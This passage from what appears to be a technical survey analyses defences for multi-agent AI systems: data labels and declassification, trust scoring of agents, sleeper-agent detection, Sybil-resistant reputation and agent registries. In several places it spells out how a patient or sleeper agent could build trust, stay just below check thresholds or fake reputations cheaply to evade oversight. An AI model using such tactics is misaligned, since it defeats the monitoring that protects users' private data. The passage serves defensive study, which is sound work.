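Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise. They write that if each possible link has a 30% chance of existing, the network needs 70% fewer links than a mesh and performs almost as well. But the five-agent random network they tested happened to have 70% of all possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh. The five-agent results don't show that a much sparser network would perform as well.

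Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents looks more promising. This reduced the total loss in every network, since the other agents were more likely to stay free of the label. The excess loss rose in networks with indirect routes, because relaying data through other agents loses part of this gain. A clinic could give one agent all the tools that read medical records and let it write directly to the few agents that need those records.

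The number of links is a rough measure of the work involved. Inside one framework, a monitor like Maris intercepts all messages in the same part of the software, so an extra link adds little work. Between organisations, each link may need its own contract and policy, so the simulation's trade-off is more realistic there. The simulated coordinator is an agent that retains every label, and the loss in a star would be smaller if ordinary code relayed the messages without storing them.

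The simulation probably overstates how many calls a real system would lose, because a secret label doesn't block every call. For example, the assistant may still write to the clinic after reading the diagnosis. But even the ideal network lost some calls, so a network with a good layout still needs a way to remove labels.

### Who may remove a label

The employer has to learn about the user's absence, so someone must be able to permit exceptions. Declassification is the deliberate release of a less revealing version of protected data. Endorsement, the equivalent for integrity, means treating certain untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The assistant needs both to turn the clinic's confirmation into a calendar entry.

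The systems above suggest the following division of authority:

| Who decides | On what evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer, in advance | The output has a fixed form that can hold little information | The employer may receive the date, start and end of an absence |
| The data's owner, case by case | Authenticated consent that names the data and the recipient | The user releases her diagnosis to claim paid sick leave |
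| An isolated checker | A comparison of the draft with the protected records | The assistant may send a colleague a message about lunch |

Restricting answers to a fixed form limits how much information can leak. In FIDES, a label can include the data's type, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer but block a paragraph from the same source. The deployer also has to limit the number of questions, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 1,024 diagnoses.

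Consent has to come from the owner through a channel the software can verify. In one of the older attacks that Shim and colleagues repeated, the attacker posed as the patient, sent a message agreeing to the disclosure, and then referred to that message. Consent can also be withdrawn. One of Maris's policies blocks access to a supplier's data unless the supplier has consented and has not since withdrawn consent.

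The agent that wants to send data shouldn't decide whether to release it. In SafeFlow, a model may point to evidence, but its explanation can't remove a label. Code allows a risky action only if the task requires it and the target is authorised. The decision to release should also rest on trusted data, even if the request has a valid signature, because an attacker could otherwise plant a request to declassify something and let the assistant carry it out.

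If the owner were asked about every exception, she would soon approve requests without reading them. FlowSeal asks her only when the agent wants to share protected data with an unapproved recipient, but it asks too rarely. In a test where the owner would always have agreed, the agent often didn't ask, and it delivered only 32.7% of the requested facts, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences.

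The deployer's rule for absences is enough for the appointment. Code takes the confirmed time from the clinic's reply, checks that it is one of the times the user offered, and fills in the date, start and end. Labels do not stop cooperating agents from hiding data in permitted content, such as the choice between two equally suitable times. The monitor should also log each release and its recipient, so that a later deletion request can reach everyone who received the data.

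## Scoring the trustworthiness of agents within one system

A label records where data came from and who may read it, but it doesn't predict how the agent holding the data will behave. Suppose the clinic runs separate agents for records, bookings and billing. The billing agent has valid credentials and is allowed to receive diagnoses. Its credentials stay valid even if it starts adding false charges or harmful instructions to its messages.

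A trust score estimates an agent's future behaviour from its past acts. It can help the clinic decide which messages to accept, which to check first and which agents to cut off. Because the clinic runs all the agents, it can read their messages and rate them itself, without relying on outside ratings that one party could fake by posing as many.

### The beta score

Many scoring systems build on the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. Its basic formula is

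score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" count the agent's past acts. A new agent starts at 0.5. After 18 good acts it has 19/20 = 0.95, and one betrayal lowers that only to 19/21 = 0.905. If the clinic trusts every agent above 0.9, this agent keeps its access. A second betrayal would bring it down to 0.864.

A longer record protects the agent even more. After 180 good acts, it takes 20 betrayals to push the score below 0.9. An attacker can therefore complete routine tasks, which take almost no effort, until the agent gains access to something worth stealing. After one betrayal, 19 more good acts restore the old score of 0.95.

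Designers usually respond by counting bad acts more heavily and letting old acts fade. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, do both. After each act, their software multiplies both counts by 0.985, then adds 1 for a good act or 3 for a bad one. An agent can never accumulate credit for more than about 67 good acts. If it behaves well in a share ρ of cases, and ω is the weight of a bad act, its score settles at

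ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time settles at a trust score of 0.75. Fading also helps the attacker, because a betrayal loses half its weight after 46 further acts.

### Using scores as weights

A team can also use scores to decide how much each agent's opinion counts. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this with a formula from the social sciences, which closely matched the behaviour of real teams of language models. In simplified form:

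new belief = s × initial belief + (1 − s) × weighted average of the other agents' beliefs

Here s is the agent's stubbornness. Suppose four honest agents start certain of the right answer, with s = 0.2, and one attacker insists on a wrong one. If every agent gives the other four equal weight, the honest agents' confidence in the right answer settles at 50%. If they cut the attacker's weight from 25% to 5%, their confidence settles at 83%.

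With s = 0, the attacker eventually wins at any weight above zero. Lower weights therefore help only if agents keep some of their initial view. Otherwise the operator has to cut the attacker off completely.

### How A-Trust judges a message

All these scores depend on someone judging whether an act was good. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that automates this judgement for messages. It rates them on six dimensions: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality.

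Instead of asking a model for its opinion, A-Trust measures the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text. The model computes them in parallel units called heads. The process works as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message together with the task and the earlier conversation.
2. For each of its 32 heads, the software measures how much attention the last token pays to the tokens of the message. It averages the result over the model's 32 layers, which gives 32 numbers.
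3. Six small statistical classifiers convert these numbers into six probabilities, one for a violation of each dimension.
4. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message before the receiving agent sees it.

The classifiers' training dataset contained more than 20,000 messages, and each bad message violated exactly one dimension. Bad messages generally attracted more attention than sound ones, and different violations activated different attention heads. Factual errors were the hardest to recognise. A single threshold caught 91% of them but also rejected 33% of messages without factual errors, so the system sends doubtful cases to a model with access to Google Search.

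In tests with three team structures and four sets of tasks, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the same dimensions, caught 50% to 68% and took 11.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 for A-Trust. One attack altered messages to make the team refuse its task. It succeeded in 74% to 95% of cases without protection and in 14% to 25% with A-Trust. The paper reports an accuracy loss below 2% on ordinary tasks, but its results show the error rate rising by up to 4.1 percentage points.

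The management system around A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

However, an agent that attacked in every other message would have slightly less than half of its messages flagged, so the rule would never remove it. About one in six of its attacks would also get past the message filter. He et al. argue that their system would expose agents that build up trust before attacking, but they did not test this.

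### How DynaTrust cuts links

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed specifically to counter sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. The system represents the team as a graph in which each agent is a node and each permission to exchange messages is a link. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0.

A small, fast model first screens each message. Clearly harmless messages go straight through. A jury of other agents with relevant expertise and high scores decides on the rest, with each juror's vote weighted by its trust score multiplied by its stated confidence. The verdict updates the sender's beta score, and harmful messages count much more heavily than harmless ones. If the score falls below 0.3, the software cuts all the sender's links and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

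The researchers tested this on teams that write code, using four frameworks and five models, with one attack for every five ordinary tasks:

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, stopped 48.7% of the attacks. DynaTrust's main advantage over immediate isolation is that a single mistake doesn't end an agent's work. The changing scores account for only part of its success. Without them, DynaTrust still stopped about 80% of attacks on average, but it wrongly flagged almost three times as many harmless tasks.

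Tolerance for mistakes also gives a sleeper agent more time to attack. In one 100-turn run, the agent mixed attacks with useful work. Its score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered each time, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. Until then, the jury could still block individual messages, but the agent stayed connected.

Old acts keep their full weight in DynaTrust's formula, so a longer history of good acts would delay an agent's loss of trust even further. If the basic beta formula counted each betrayal ten times, the trust score of an agent with 18 good acts would fall below 0.3 at its fifth detected betrayal, and that of an agent with 180 good acts at its 43rd.

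Replacing the agent with a copy removes an instruction that an attacker planted in the old agent's memory, but it wouldn't remove a hidden trigger in the model itself, and the copy starts with full trust. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that several malicious agents with the same expertise could dominate a jury and approve each other's messages.

### What higher trust did to disclosure

A-Trust and DynaTrust look for messages that could mislead or harm the receiver. A trusted agent can also receive too much information. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, running 1,488 conversations between pairs of agents in 19 invented scenarios, such as a company warehouse, a submarine and a colony on Mars. One agent held sensitive information, and the other asked for help with a task.

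The paper describes trust as a number set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but its published scripts express it in words. The agent with the secret reads either "You don't trust Jay at all" or "You trust Jay very much". The experiment therefore tests how a model reacts to being told how much it trusts someone, rather than how it reacts to a trust score earned over time.

The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the agent revealed anything beyond the minimum the task needed. For a request about a team's total payroll, the minimum is the total, so a list of names and salaries counts as over-exposure. These are the rates in one framework, AgentScope:

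| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The rate also varied with the framework. With DeepSeek at low trust, it was 12% in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen, where higher trust raised it only to 56%.

Some of this disclosure may be reasonable. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the password to rescue the gold. A manager who trusts the employee has good reason to share it, but the study's strictest standard counts any sensitive disclosure against the agent. Unexpected or urgent requests led to over-exposure in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for impersonation, perhaps because the models detected the more obvious attacks.

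Xu and colleagues also conclude that higher trust improves task success, which would mean that better cooperation requires the extra exposure. Their paper lacks evidence for this. The success rates they give for Llama 3 8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to the model's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite shows over-exposure. In the MNC tests described earlier, agents that shared less completed more tasks.

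Two defences reduced the effect. Splitting a secret among several agents cut Llama's rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, and a guardian agent that reviews disclosures cut it to 36%. Both raised its rate at low trust, from 5% to 15% and 9% respectively. A simpler precaution is to keep trust scores out of the agents' prompts. Ordinary code can use the scores to decide which checks to run without prompting a model to be less careful.

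### Fewer or more checks for trusted agents

The usual policy relaxes checks as trust rises, which saves time and rewards reliable agents. *MIN-Trust*, whose message filter appeared earlier, does the opposite for sensitive data. Its rule sets a verification level V from 0 (none) to 3 (full), depending on the sensitivity s of the data, from 1 to 4. Public data needs no verification. For everything else,

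V = max(1, s/2 + h)

with s/2 rounded to a whole number. The value of h is 1 if the trust score is above a high threshold and 0 otherwise. The most sensitive data thus gets level 2 at low trust and level 3 at high trust. Full verification requires evidence and sources that an auditor can trace.

The reasoning is that long cooperation increases the danger because conventional systems gradually loosen their checks, agents accumulate data in memory, and longer conversations give attackers more chances to inject instructions. In tests with invented secrets, adding the rule to the message filter reduced the share of interactions with a leak from 12.4% to 8.9%, while task success fell from 76.8% to 74.2%.

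This comparison shows that the additional checks help, but not that checks should increase with trust, because the researchers did not test equally strict checks at every trust level. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't address agents that manipulate their scores strategically.

A small calculation makes the difference between the policies clearer. Suppose basic verification catches 50% of attempts to leak a highly sensitive record, enhanced verification 80% and full verification 95%. These rates are invented. The usual policy moves from full to basic verification as trust rises, while MIN-Trust moves from enhanced to full. The table shows the chance that one attempt succeeds:

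| Agent that tries to leak | Usual policy | MIN-Trust | Full checks for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent with a low score | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Patient adversary with a high score | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Patient adversary that keeps a medium score | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Honest agent with a high score, later compromised | 50% | 5% | 5% |

A patient adversary benefits most from the usual policy, which weakens the checks just when betrayal becomes worthwhile. MIN-Trust removes this advantage, but an adversary that understands its rule can deliberately fail an occasional check to stay just below the high threshold and face only enhanced verification.

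An attacker who takes over an honest agent inherits its good score. Under the usual policy, the score then falls too slowly. If the threshold for high trust is 0.9 and checks detect half of the leaks, an agent with 18 good acts loses its privileges after two detected leaks, and about two others succeed before then. With 180 good acts, about 20 leaks succeed first. MIN-Trust checks high-scoring agents most strictly, so it applies full verification from the start of the takeover. But it updates trust from the last 10 interactions, so an attacker may be able to lower the score quickly and escape the strictest checks.

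An attacker may not need to take over the trusted agent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how someone can compromise a low-scoring agent and plant instructions in the data it supplies to a high-scoring one. Users then accept the result because of the high-scoring agent's reputation. An integrity label would still mark the result as untrusted, whereas a score describes only the agent that sent it.

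For a company that controls all its agents, the safest policy is to base checks on the sensitivity of the data and add more when an agent's score is low. An agent with a high score can still get more work or faster handling of public data. The drawback is more checking of reliable agents, which may be too slow for some tasks.

### Competence and discretion

Both policies depend on scores that reflect how an agent handles secrets, but scores usually reflect whether it finishes its tasks. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026), for instance, describes a framework that evaluates agents by the success, quality and speed of their work, and prefers agents with good records when it assigns tasks. An agent that works well but shares too much information could therefore receive more tasks, and more private data with them.

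The office tests of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, show how far the two qualities can diverge. The table converts their results into beta scores for 100 tasks, first counting a completed task as a good act and then counting a task without a leak as one:

| Model and software | Score for completing tasks | Score for not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 0.97 | 0.12 |
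| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 0.98 | 0.06 |

A manager who looked only at completed tasks would rank Gemini first, although it leaked data in 94.4% of its tasks.

Raters seldom notice such leaks. An agent that assigns a task sees the result but not necessarily what the worker wrote to others along the way. If the assigning agent receives a diagnosis it doesn't need, its work goes on as usual, so it has no reason to complain, and the leak is recorded as a good act. *MIN-Trust* similarly warns that accumulated trust may reflect completed tasks and be weak evidence of how an agent treats sensitive information.

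A-Trust also doesn't check whether a message reveals something it shouldn't. If the user's assistant tells her employer that she will be out on Tuesday for a scan, the message meets all six of A-Trust's standards (it is true, consistent, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written) but still reveals her medical treatment.

Even if a general trust score includes discretion, an agent that leaks data can still score well when good work makes up for the leaks. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) combines valid reasoning, respect for policies, respect for tool limits, and avoidance of unsafe disclosures into one compliance score. If these four parts counted equally, an agent that leaked every time but was perfect in the other three would still get 0.75.

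Nipu and colleagues offer a better way to combine scores. They rate five aspects of trust separately and use a formula that stays close to the lowest one:

combined score = (average of T⁻⁶ over all aspects)^(−1/6)

where T is the score for one aspect. With four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.76, but this formula gives 0.26. (The full version also lets weakness in one aspect lower the others and gives more weight to aspects that have recently caused harm.) None of their five aspects is discretion, but a developer could add it, and a leaking agent could no longer compensate with good work.

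They tested the method in a simulation without language models. An agent stayed agreeable but began to give mostly false answers, and the system withdrew its permissions after 3.1 steps on average. With their settings, however, the score for factual reliability would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.68 in three steps, and would need about ten to reach the threshold of 0.55. So the combined score must have been just above the threshold before the attack. A few honest mistakes might also have led the system to withdraw permissions, but the paper doesn't report how often it did so wrongly.

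To score discretion, a company has to look for leaks deliberately, for example by running an audit like AgentLeak's on randomly chosen ordinary tasks. The detector's errors then affect the score. AgentLeak's full set of detectors finds 93% of leaks and wrongly flags 4.8% of clean texts. At those rates, if each flag counts as ten bad acts, an agent that never leaks settles at a score of 0.66, and one that leaks in 30% of its messages settles at 0.18. The score clearly separates the two, but a clinic that cut off every agent scoring below 0.7 would cut off both, including the one that never leaks.

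## Reputation among agents with different owners

The clinic can score its own agents, but the user's assistant can't score a clinic it has never dealt with. It has to rely on reports from other agents, which a reputation system combines into a score. That score is meaningful only if the reports come from separate parties. But new agents are very easy to create, so one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack.

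### Why an agent can't count strangers

Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions. He examined the two alternatives, in which an agent either tests each newcomer itself or accepts newcomers that others vouch for.

A test could be a puzzle that takes a computer one minute to solve. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 agents. All newcomers also have to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another.

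Vouching also fails to keep out fake identities. If agents accept any newcomer that three accepted agents vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can exploit vouching if honest agents test newcomers at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of three. In this way, 3,000 honest agents could vouch for 1,000 fake ones.

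It can be hard to see that a system relies on a central authority. Some systems identify computers by their internet addresses, which helps only because a central body allocates the addresses. Douceur warns that a change in how that body works can unintentionally remove the protection.

### What newcomers have to pay

Identities that are easy to create also let an agent with a bad record return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss this causes everyone else. In their model, participants meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or exploit the other. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the exploiter gets 2 and the victim loses 1.

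When nobody can change names, full cooperation is stable, because others punish a cheat in the next round. When names are free, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives only if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established participants sometimes exploit them and they accept it. A fresh start becomes expensive, so established participants keep their names and behave. The average payoff per round is

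1 − α / (2 − α)

where α is the share of participants who leave and are replaced each round. With α = 10% the average is 0.947 instead of 1, and with α = 25% it is 0.857. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where mistakes occasionally happen. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a cost of cheap names, even when most newcomers are honest.

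For agents, the dues could be a trial period in which a new agent handles only requests without private data. This deters betrayal only if an agent loses more by going through the trial than it gains by betraying, which is doubtful if the first real task includes a valuable medical record. The model also assumes that everyone can see how each participant behaved in the past. A patient may never find out that her clinic sold her data, and the clinic's history would then still show cooperation.

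### EigenTrust with three agents

A reputation system can give more weight to raters who have a good reputation themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious members were supplying fake files. Each agent i rates every agent j it has dealt with:

s(i, j) = satisfactory transactions − unsatisfactory transactions

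The system sets negative ratings to zero and scales the rest so that each agent's ratings add up to 1:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / (sum of max(s(i, k), 0) over all agents k)

This keeps an agent from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. One drawback is that a bad experience counts the same as no experience. The system then updates every agent's trust score t repeatedly until the scores stop changing:

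new t(j) = (1 − a) × (sum of c(i, j) × t(i) over all agents i) + a × p(j)

Here p distributes some trust in advance among agents that the operators know to be reliable, and a determines how much those agents count.

Suppose the network consists of agents A, B and C. The operators trust only A in advance, and a = 0.2.

| Rater | Net ratings | Scaled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 6, C: 2 | B: 0.75, C: 0.25 |
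| B | A: 4, C: −3 | A: 1 |
| C | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |

A starts with a score of 1, and B and C start with 0. After the first update, B has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and A and C have 0.2 each. The second update gives 0.76 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.04 for C. The scores settle at 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11.

Now C creates a Sybil, D. C and D give each other perfect ratings and rate no one else. The scores settle at 0.38 for A, 0.23 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.17 for D. With one fake identity, C has doubled its score, which is now almost as high as that of the honest B. More Sybils of this kind would not raise C's score again, because trust enters the group only through A's rating of C, and some of it returns to A at every update. If A had never had a good experience with C, both C and D would score zero.

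In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced downloads of fake files, even when up to 70% of the members formed a malicious group. They stress that the pre-trusted agents are essential and that none of them can belong to such a group. A single marketplace can choose the pre-trusted agents, but it isn't clear who would choose them on the open internet. The method also assumes that those who supply good files give honest ratings. This assumption can fail, because a clinic could treat its patients well and still give dishonest praise to its owner's other businesses.

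### Which reputation functions can resist Sybils

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof (summarised in Xia and Wang, 2026, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*). Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which agent has which name.

An attacker can copy the entire network, replacing every agent with a Sybil and every real rating with a fake one. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the Sybil that imitates the most trusted agent gets the same score as that agent.

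Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof. These calculate trust from a particular starting point, such as the agent that is asking. A copied network doesn't help the attacker if no trust flows into it from that starting point. But a fixed starting point isn't sufficient. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents has one, and C still profited from its Sybil. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposed stronger requirements for systems that record the work participants do for each other.

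### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

Developers have nevertheless built open reputation systems for AI agents. ERC-8004 began operating in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single party controls. It has three registries:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- **Reputation.** Clients publish ratings, each with a value and up to two tags, such as "uptime".
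- **Validation.** Independent checkers record whether an agent did a piece of work correctly.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers found no working validation registry, so the study covers only the other two registries, which hold the registrations and ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
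|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a fabricated reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

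A service endpoint is an address where others can reach the agent. The paper's abstract calls these endpoints live, but the analysis counts those that agents declare in their files, so even fewer may respond. Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and grouping reviewers with a common source. A common source isn't proof, since a company that pays the first fees for many customers could also link unrelated people. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, which supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers had written 96.3% of the ratings. Where an agent also had other feedback, the flagged ratings had typically raised its score on Ethereum and lowered it on BNB Smart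 Chain.

Fabrication is cheap because a rating costs only the transaction fee. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a new account. It also calculates a plain average and allows almost any number as a rating. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

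Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 makes this harder, but not by much. An attacker who wants to lift the average to τ then needs

n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

An assistant could learn little from the ratings even if they were honest. Under the tag "review", some clients used a scale up to 5 and others up to 100. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the client had used the agent. Each identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so someone could buy a trusted name and then misuse it.

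The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the plain average to serve as a trust score. They expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems this requires don't exist yet. They propose six repairs:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
2. Give every tag a fixed unit and range.
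3. Use a median or trimmed average, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
4. Require evidence of a payment or a completed task, or at least show which ratings have it.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, for example through a deposit.
6. Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and limit each group's influence.

They did not test these changes. The first two would make the registry more usable but wouldn't stop an attacker. A median resists one extreme rating, but Ethereum's agents have two ratings on average, and three new accounts can outvote two honest ones. An attacker can also easily produce payment evidence by having those accounts pay the attacker's own agent, because the money comes back. The last two changes address the real weakness, although an attacker can hide a common funding source by sending money to each account from a different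 address.

### Anduin's payment paths

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of circular payments by starting from providers that a buyer already pays. The system uses x402, a protocol through which agents pay for online services, usually in tiny amounts. Because these payments are public, the system doesn't need written reviews.

Suppose the user's assistant has paid a translation agent $4 and now needs an agent that summarises medical records. Two other buyers have used both the translation agent and a certain records agent:

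| Buyer | Paid to the translation agent | Paid to the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's assistant | $4 | – |
| Buyer X | $8 | $8 |
| Buyer Y | $1 | $1 |

A max-flow calculation treats each amount as the capacity of a pipe and finds how much could flow from the assistant to the translation agent, then to the other buyers, and from them to the records agent. The pipes through X can carry $8 and those through Y $1, but the first pipe can carry only $4, so the score is 4.

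This basic version often can't separate good candidates because they all reach the same limit, and it produced ties for 78% of buyers. A second version calculates each buyer's flow separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third and best version multiplies the first pipe's capacity by the number of buyers who used both services, which gives 2 × $4 = $8. All of this can flow through X, so the score is 8.

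Suppose an attacker sets up a rival records agent and 1,000 fake buyers. The fake buyers can pay the rival any amount, since the attacker keeps the money apart from fees. But they connect to the assistant only if they also pay the translation agent, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. In all three versions, the rival's score can't exceed the total that the fake buyers pay to providers the assistant already uses. To beat a score of 8, the attacker has to spend more than $8, whether through one fake buyer or 1,000.

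Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. They calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked whether the next new provider a buyer chose was the top-rated candidate. They also calculated what it would cost to put a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list.

| Rating method | Predicted the next provider | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
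|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Customers in common (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, basic version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, multiplied capacity | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The best version of Anduin was about as accurate as collaborative filtering, the usual method of recommending what similar customers bought, but manipulating it cost 23 times as much. The $8,259 equals 20% of what the buyers in the test had spent.

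These sums are still small. The test covered 813 buyers, so first place cost about $10 per buyer. First place with the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost $291. That may be enough to protect purchases worth a few cents, but it won't deter someone who wants the medical records that buyers send with their payments.

The security proof also makes two assumptions that a patient attacker can break. The first is that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses. If the attacker owned the translation agent, it would also get back the fake buyers' payments to that agent, and a high score would cost only the fees. The second is that no honest buyer has paid the fake provider. An agent that works well for months while copying its customers' data would have many honest buyers, and Anduin would recommend it at no cost to the attacker.

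This second weakness matters most for private data, because payment shows that a buyer used an agent, not that the agent handled the data carefully. The earlier gap between competence and discretion suggests that buyers will keep paying an agent if they don't notice its leaks. The test also measures only which provider a buyer paid next, not the quality of the service. Public payment records can also reveal which clinics someone uses.

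New buyers get no ratings from Anduin until they pay someone, and new providers get none until a connected buyer pays them. Few buyers return often enough to benefit. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days.

### Why one skill shouldn't vouch for another

A good translation agent may be bad at summarising medical records. Xia and Wang tested the value of scoring agents separately for each app, using published results for 14 agents on the same 168 tasks in seven apps. The best agent overall succeeded in 48.8% of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%, but that probably overstates the gain because the agents were chosen and scored on the same results. On a harder set of tasks, separate scores hardly helped.

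Separate scores also leave less evidence for each one. A system can compensate by borrowing evidence from related skills:

score = (n₁ × r₁ + β × n₂ × r₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of tasks an agent has done in the skill in question, and r₁ is its success rate. Similarly, n₂ and r₂ are the task count and success rate for a related skill, and β is the weight given to evidence from that skill. In simulations, using this evidence reduced bad choices when agents differed a lot, evidence was scarce, and the skills were actually related.

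An attacker can exploit this transfer. Xia and Wang gave a simulated attacker a perfect record at taking notes and no record at phone tasks, a skill in which the honest agents' results were closely related to their results in note-taking. Since n₁ = 0, its score for phone tasks was

(β × n₂ × 1) / (β × n₂) = 1

The weight and the number of tasks cancel out, so one easy success in note-taking gave the attacker a perfect score for phone tasks, however small the weight. The system then chose the attacker for phone tasks, and the shortfall in competence compared with the best choice rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting how much evidence an agent could collect did not help, nor did estimating β from the data, because the two skills were related among honest agents.

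The defense that worked was a rule that an agent may not borrow evidence for a skill until it has attempted at least one task in that skill. This reduced the attack's benefit to zero. Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can get around the rule by attempting a task and failing. With β = 0.1, an attacker that failed one such task but had 24 successes in the easy skill would score 2.4 / 3.4 = 0.71, and one with 90 successes would score 0.9. The rule may therefore raise the number of tasks an attack needs from one to dozens.

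*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) avoids borrowing by giving every agent a separate record, or card, for each type of work. Each card also shows how strictly the results were checked. In the paper's example, a marketplace must choose between two agents for a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. The first has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security tasks that only automatic scanners checked. The second has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed 85% of the audits. A single score would favour the first agent, but the security cards favour the second.

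The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its main drawback is that every agent becomes a newcomer each time it tries a new type of work, which makes borrowing tempting again. But the idea would suit private data well, because a marketplace could add a card for discretion based only on leak-test results.

### Deposits, proof of code and liability

Since reputation says little about newcomers and hidden leaks, an assistant may need other grounds for trust. One is a deposit that an agent's owner loses if the agent misbehaves. It deters a rational owner only if

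chance of being caught × deposit > gain from misconduct

A deposit that protects one customer may be far too small for an agent with many. Suppose a stolen medical record sells for $100 and the agent's owner has a 10% chance of being caught. The deposit then has to exceed $1,000 to make selling the record unprofitable. If the agent holds records from 50 patients and can sell them all at once, the gain is $5,000, and the deposit has to exceed $50,000 at the same odds.

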